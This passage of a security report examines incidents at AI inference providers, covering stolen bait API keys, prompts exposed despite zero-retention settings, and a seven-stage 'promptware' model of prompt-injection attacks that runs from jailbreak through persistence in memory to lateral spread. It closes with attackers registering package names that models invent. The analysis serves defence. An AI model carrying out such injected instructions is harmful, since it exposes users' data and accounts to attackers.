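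Moore found signs of compromise at three or more providers. The largest theft took about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October, according to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*. The thieves tested some keys within hours and made tens of thousands of requests to Amazon with the stolen keys. They looked through storage and password stores, created user accounts to keep their access, and tried to switch on language models.

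A thief who copies a prompt but ignores the bait key in it goes undetected, so the results are a minimum. Dragos thinks the thieves almost certainly copied real customers' prompts, since the providers processed these alongside the bait. That is a reasonable inference, but use of the bait keys doesn't prove it.

The share of prompts or providers affected is harder to estimate. The 200 keys are about one in 10,000 of the prompts, but that isn't the chance of a leak, because many of the prompts presumably went to providers that no one had broken into, and the thieves may not have tried every key they copied. Press accounts of the study don't give the number of providers tested, so we can't convert "at least three" to a percentage. Under30CEO reports that Moore's team mapped roughly 2,000 routes that a request can take, hundreds of which included a system they couldn't identify. That doesn't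 give the number of providers either, since a single provider may be on many routes.

Systems belonging to a Chinese AI laboratory opened the bait addresses in more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", settings under which providers should not routinely store prompts. UA.News also reports the same result for requests sent through some US companies that resold the laboratory's models. Opening a link isn't the same as stealing a key, and an automated program may have done it, but it means the marking didn't keep the prompts private.

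Some resellers on a marketplace could also read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools, without breaking into anything. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* points out that the study doesn't show that all providers disclose conversations.

Dragos published its results on 19 November, and three days later OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model), according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). The three removed providers may not be the three that thieves broke into, because OpenRouter's announcement also covers providers that appeared to be breaking their own data policies. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt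 Theft* reports that Phala, Together AI and Novita had posted disclosures, but doesn't connect them to the removals.

According to Under30CEO, all three breached providers did not know about the thefts until Dragos told them, although the earliest had begun in mid-July. Without the bait, these thefts might never have been recorded in an incident database. A customer whose real key leaked this way would have seen only an unexplained bill or an intruder in its cloud account, and nothing would have linked either one to a prompt. None of the reported thefts required anyone to manipulate a model.

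*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a smaller experiment with bait on web servers. Six rented machines pretending to be xAI's web crawler took about 50 bait AWS credentials in six days. Within ten seconds of each theft, they tried the credential on Amazon's cheapest model, apparently to see whether it worked. Every attempt failed because the account's rules denied all requests, as shown on ai.rud.is (2026), the blog that published the post. The six machines probably belonged to one operator, so the 50 thefts are evidence of how fast a thief can work but not of how many thieves there are.

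*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (Axios, 2026) also reports that Cisco's Talos group studied prompt histories hackers had accidentally left open online, and that some of these hackers seemed to be using companies' stolen AI accounts and API tokens instead of paying. More careful hackers may behave differently. mbgsec, a security researcher's blog, calls stolen access a great way to avoid detection, which is another reason to expect that such thefts are undercounted.

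### Thirty-six attacks in the promptware sample

Brodt and colleagues tried to describe how far attacks that begin with a prompt can go. They call such attacks "promptware" and divide them into seven stages:

1. **Initial access.** The attacker's text gets into the model's input.
2. **Privilege escalation.** A jailbreak gets the model to do what it would otherwise refuse.
3. **Reconnaissance.** The injected instructions get the application to gather information that helps the attack.
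4. **Persistence.** The instructions are saved in the application's memory or its documents, so they outlast the session.
5. **Command and control.** The attacker directs the attack while it is running.
6. **Lateral movement.** The attack spreads to other applications or people.
7. **Actions on objective.** The attacker takes data, moves money or does other damage.

Brodt and colleagues analysed 36 prominent studies and real incidents affecting production systems. According to the abstract, at least 21 attacks (58 per cent of the sample) reached four or more stages, but the figure in the introduction is 15 (42 per cent). The researchers also found that attacks had typically grown from three stages to five in about three years.

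Their sample combines demonstrations with incidents, so it shows what attackers could do, not how often they do it. Choosing prominent attacks probably favours elaborate ones, since a researcher who gets through five stages is more likely to attract attention. The growth from three stages to five may therefore partly reflect more ambitious research. Attacks with more stages also don't necessarily do more damage, as the attacker who ordered the transfer from Grok's wallet needed very few.

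The sample can't show how many incidents come from poor integration, because an attack counts as promptware only if it starts with a prompt. That definition excludes the thefts from Drift and Context.ai, however much damage they did.

### Counting integration failures

Many of the known incidents come from the way companies connected their systems. The replay of the seven cases, the five real attacks in PointGuard's tracker and the thefts that Dragos detected all support this. In Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first* (2026), Jaushin Lee, chief executive of the security company Zentera Systems, says that most active supply-chain incidents hit ordinary developer workflows and public software registries, while poisoned models and compromised MCP servers appear mainly in research. He recommends dividing networks so that a compromised machine can't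 reach the others. His company sells this kind of protection, but evidence from other sources agrees with his description of the incidents.

No source here shows what percentage of incidents are "integration failures", and the figure would be hard to produce even with perfect records because it would depend on who classified the incidents. EchoLeak needed both a model that followed instructions in an email and a page that could send data out, so one database might list it under prompt injection and another under a faulty filter. PointGuard describes the Instagram case as a flaw in a chatbot, while Meta blames separate code.

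Lee describes an attack that is even harder to attribute to either the model or the system around it. Models sometimes invent the names of software packages when they write code. In a campaign called Phantom Raven, attackers registered such names in public registries and published malware under them, so that a developer's script or an agent would install it automatically. Either a model that didn't invent names or a rule allowing only approved packages would have prevented this.

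The evidence on how common prompt injection is in real attacks is biased in both directions. Demonstrations make it look more common than the evidence of theft suggests. But a successful injection may leave only a normal-looking request in the logs, as EchoLeak would have, whereas a stolen key often produces a bill that somebody eventually questions, so injection could be causing more losses than anyone has recorded. Lee himself warns that an attack known only from research could make headlines overnight if one campaign using it were discovered in the wild.
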